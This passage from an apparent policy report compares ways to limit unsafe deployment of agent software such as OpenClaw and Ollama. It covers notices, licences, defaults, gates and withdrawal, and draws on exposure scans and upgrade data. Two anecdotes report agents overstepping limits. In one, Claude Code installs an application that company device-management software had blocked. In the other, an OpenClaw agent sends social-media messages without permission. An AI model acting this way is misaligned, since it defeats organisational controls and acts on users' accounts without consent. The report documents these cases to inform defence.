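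The advice is voluntary, and IMDA has not published a survey of whether organisations followed it. The Dutch data protection authority warned against running OpenClaw on systems with sensitive data, according to CoClaw's *The OpenClaw Security Nightmare* (2026). There seems to be no measurement of that warning's effect either.

The advisory firm Gartner called OpenClaw an "unacceptable cybersecurity risk" (Buntz, 2026, *Open season*), and some companies banned it. Fortune (2026) expected large companies to adopt it slowly, but quoted a security executive who saw little chance of suppressing users' curiosity. If the executive is right, a ban may lead employees to run the agent on their own computers instead of company laptops, where the company could have seen it.

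Even a technical block can fail. Cobus Greyling of the AI company Kore.ai told Buntz about an employee whose company's device-management software had blocked an application. The employee asked Claude Code to install it, and the agent did. This is one second-hand story about an unnamed application, from someone whose company sells more tightly controlled agents. The weakness is plausible, though, because a block that stops people from clicking "install" may not stop an agent that runs commands for them.

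### What OpenClaw's defaults control

A default is a setting that applies unless the user changes it. Unlike a notice, it affects people who read nothing.

OpenClaw has several strict defaults for network access, including a local-only control panel. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, set-up also generates a token, even for local use, and the program will not start if an operator opens the panel to a network without setting up authentication.

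Containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run, are the exception. Inside one, OpenClaw listens by default on all of the container's network connections, because otherwise programs outside the container could not reach the panel. Whether strangers on the internet can also reach the panel depends on how the operator has connected the container. This exception might be why sources disagree about the default. Censys described the panel in January as local by default, but SecurityScorecard's researchers said, according to SiliconANGLE, that OpenClaw opened it to all network interfaces by default.

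Defaults should matter less to operators who expose the control panel on purpose. *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* found that 98.6% of 17,470 exposed instances were on cloud or hosting services, and concluded that most were intentional server installations. That conclusion is a little too strong, because someone who chooses to run an agent on a cloud server has not necessarily chosen to publish its control panel, especially if a ready-made container published it for them.

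In the release notes for a test version dated 31 March, OpenClaw (2026) announced that it was tightening other defaults. Installation of an add-on would stop if a scan failed or found critically dangerous code, unless the user overrode this with a command containing the words "dangerously force unsafe install". Some programs on the same computer that OpenClaw had previously let in automatically would also need a token.

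The fall in exposed panels between April and the summer was specific to OpenClaw. Exposure of AI tools in general was growing, and the number of exposed copies of Langflow, a tool for building agents, grew by 169% in nine months, according to Censys. The spring changes don't explain the fall well, because they concerned add-ons and authentication, while the scans counted every panel they could reach, including those that required a token. An operator who adds a token makes the agent much safer without lowering the count. The number of panels that let strangers in would be a better measure, but no one seems to have published a series of it.

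OpenClaw is much looser about what an agent can do on the machine. According to IMDA, the sandbox that would keep the agent away from the user's files and passwords is off by default. Version 2.0, released in August, added a sandbox for untrusted code but also left it off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register. The new version also let users start talking to an agent sooner by postponing the complicated settings.

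*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) examined security problems that OpenClaw users reported and classified 35.3% of the weaknesses as access control failures, such as exposed panels, weak authentication and permissive defaults. One user had connected the agent to Discord and Telegram, and it began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. People tend to report what surprised them, so the percentage does not measure how common such failures are.

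Strict defaults also weaken with use. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares tools that deny most actions until the user allows them, such as OpenAI's Codex, with more permissive ones. Users of the strict tools often relax the settings and later forget they did so, and they rarely withdraw permissions. A default that requires approval for every action may therefore end up less restrictive than one that requires it only for risky actions.

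### Old installations and new defaults

An improved default helps only people who install or update the software after the change. The best evidence on how slowly people do so comes from Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet for exposed Ollama servers daily for a year from February 2025.

Like OpenClaw, Ollama accepts connections only from the local computer after an ordinary installation, but its official container image listens on every network interface. Ollama has no built-in authentication, so a stranger who reaches a server can use its models or delete them. The number of exposed servers on a given day rose from 10,473 to 16,059 over the year, despite the safe default in ordinary installations. The container image and online tutorials that tell users to open the server are likely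 reasons. Comparing exposure between container users and everyone else would show how much the default matters, but it is hard to tell from outside how a server was installed.

Xu and colleagues also checked five known security flaws. Of the internet addresses running a vulnerable version, only 0.43% to 2.90% later had a fixed version at the same address. The exposed servers became safer mainly because old addresses disappeared and new ones arrived with different versions. The percentages probably understate upgrades, since a rented server can change its address and half of all addresses appeared on five days or fewer. Even so, a publisher who fixes a default should expect the fix to spread mainly through new installations.

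Servers running n8n, an automation tool used to connect agents to other services, are similarly out of date. Hinton (2026), in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers*, reported Censys' finding that the median exposed server was 103 releases, or about four months, behind. More than half would therefore have lacked a safer default introduced three months earlier. Updating doesn't always help, because a program often keeps the settings its operator has already saved.

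Operators can upgrade quickly when they feel threatened. Cleo sells file-transfer software to companies. Before late October 2024, a median of 1.9% of the Cleo servers that Censys repeatedly observed were upgraded each month. After a critical flaw was disclosed, the rate rose to 38.4%. By January 2025, after a second fix and reports of active attacks, 63% had been upgraded.

Cleo is the strongest evidence here that a warning can change what deployers do, but its warning was very different from a README caveat. It concerned a specific danger that criminals were already exploiting and that operators could remove by installing an update. Cleo's customers had also paid for the software, so the company presumably knew how to reach many of them. Even so, few of the oldest servers were updated, perhaps because their owners had abandoned them. Jenkins, a free tool for building software, shows that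 disclosure alone isn't enough. Operators upgraded a steady 5% to 9% of its exposed servers a month, and that rate changed little when new flaws became public, according to Pogorelec.

Publishers of agent frameworks could copy part of this by stating the flaw and the fix in their warnings. An operator can act on "Version 1.4 lets anyone on your network read your files; install 1.5" but not on "research prototype".

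### What platforms can remove or gate

GitHub and Hugging Face host most of the software and models discussed here, and both can disable or delete pages. They have mostly used that power against harmful content rather than unfinished software. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes a case in which Hugging Face considered a disclaimer first.

In 2022 the machine-learning researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained an existing language model on more than 130 million posts from an extremist section of the message board 4chan. He let the bot post there more than 30,000 times and uploaded the model, GPT-4chan, to Hugging Face. Three days later the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experiment inappropriate but offered to leave the model online if Kilcher added more disclaimers and disabled the online demonstration and one-click deployment. Hugging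 Face, which had no content policy for such a case, eventually blocked all access to the model.

The company moved from a notice with some added friction to a complete block. That doesn't prove that disclaimers would have failed, since the model was a bad fit for them. A warning that the model produces hate speech won't deter someone who wants to produce it. The block also didn't affect copies people had already downloaded.

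A gate is a milder option. On Hugging Face, a publisher can make users log in, share contact details and accept terms before they download a model, and can approve each request by hand. Unlike a notice, a gate lets the publisher refuse someone the software, at least from the official page. It also gives the publisher a list of users to warn about flaws, like the list Agena had for its faulty kits.

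Gates have two weaknesses. First, the publisher has to judge strangers from what they write on a form, and DRG's signed letters show that such promises can be worth little. Second, one approved user can share the files with everyone, as happened with LLaMA within days. A permissive licence makes that sharing legal, so a gate on an MIT-licensed agent framework would last only until the first approved user republished it. A publisher who wants a lasting gate needs a restrictive licence or has to keep the software on its own servers, as Civitai does with its image generator, so that users never get a copy. GitHub has no approval step for public repositories, so the publisher would have to make the repository private and invite people individually.

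Platforms are unlikely to remove a framework just because companies use it in production. Production use doesn't breach an MIT licence, and a platform would find it very hard to detect. Cloud providers may be better placed to help. The five networks with the most exposed Ollama servers all belonged to cloud or hosting companies, and Xu and colleagues suggest that these companies notify affected customers. A provider has its customers' email addresses, while a publisher of free software usually doesn't have its users'. A provider could also block outside connections to an agent's control panel by default until the customer asks for them, even if the software's publisher never set such a default.

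### The measures compared

The evidence ratings below are judgements about whether a measure changed what deployers did. Default settings, for example, have a strong rationale but weak evidence, because scans have counted exposed software without isolating the effect of changing a setting.

| Measure | Whom it reaches | Cost to the publisher | Effect on existing copies | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
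| Notice | People who open the page or file that contains it | Almost none | None, unless the owner returns to read it | Weak. Popular tools spread despite notices, but nobody counts the people who turn away |
| Licence clause | Mainly companies with legal review | Lost users, and legal fees if the publisher sues | Applies to copies in principle, but people often drop the text | Moderate. Databricks, Together AI and Civitai changed what they did |
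| Default | Everyone who installs that version | Engineering time and complaints about inconvenience | None until the owner updates, and sometimes none then | Moderate but indirect. No published count isolates a change of default |
| Gate | Everyone who uses the official source | Staff time and fewer users | None | Good for hosted services, weak for downloads, as LLaMA's leak showed |
| Withdrawal | Newcomers who look for the official version | Lost users and outside contributors | None. Volunteers had VibeVoice copies online within a day or so | Weak. Nobody counted use before and after |
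| Regulator's action | Organisations that the regulator can find and penalise | Possibly a whole market, as DRG risked | Can make an organisation remove its copies, but misses anonymous users | Mixed. FDA letters were rare, and China published no count of removals |
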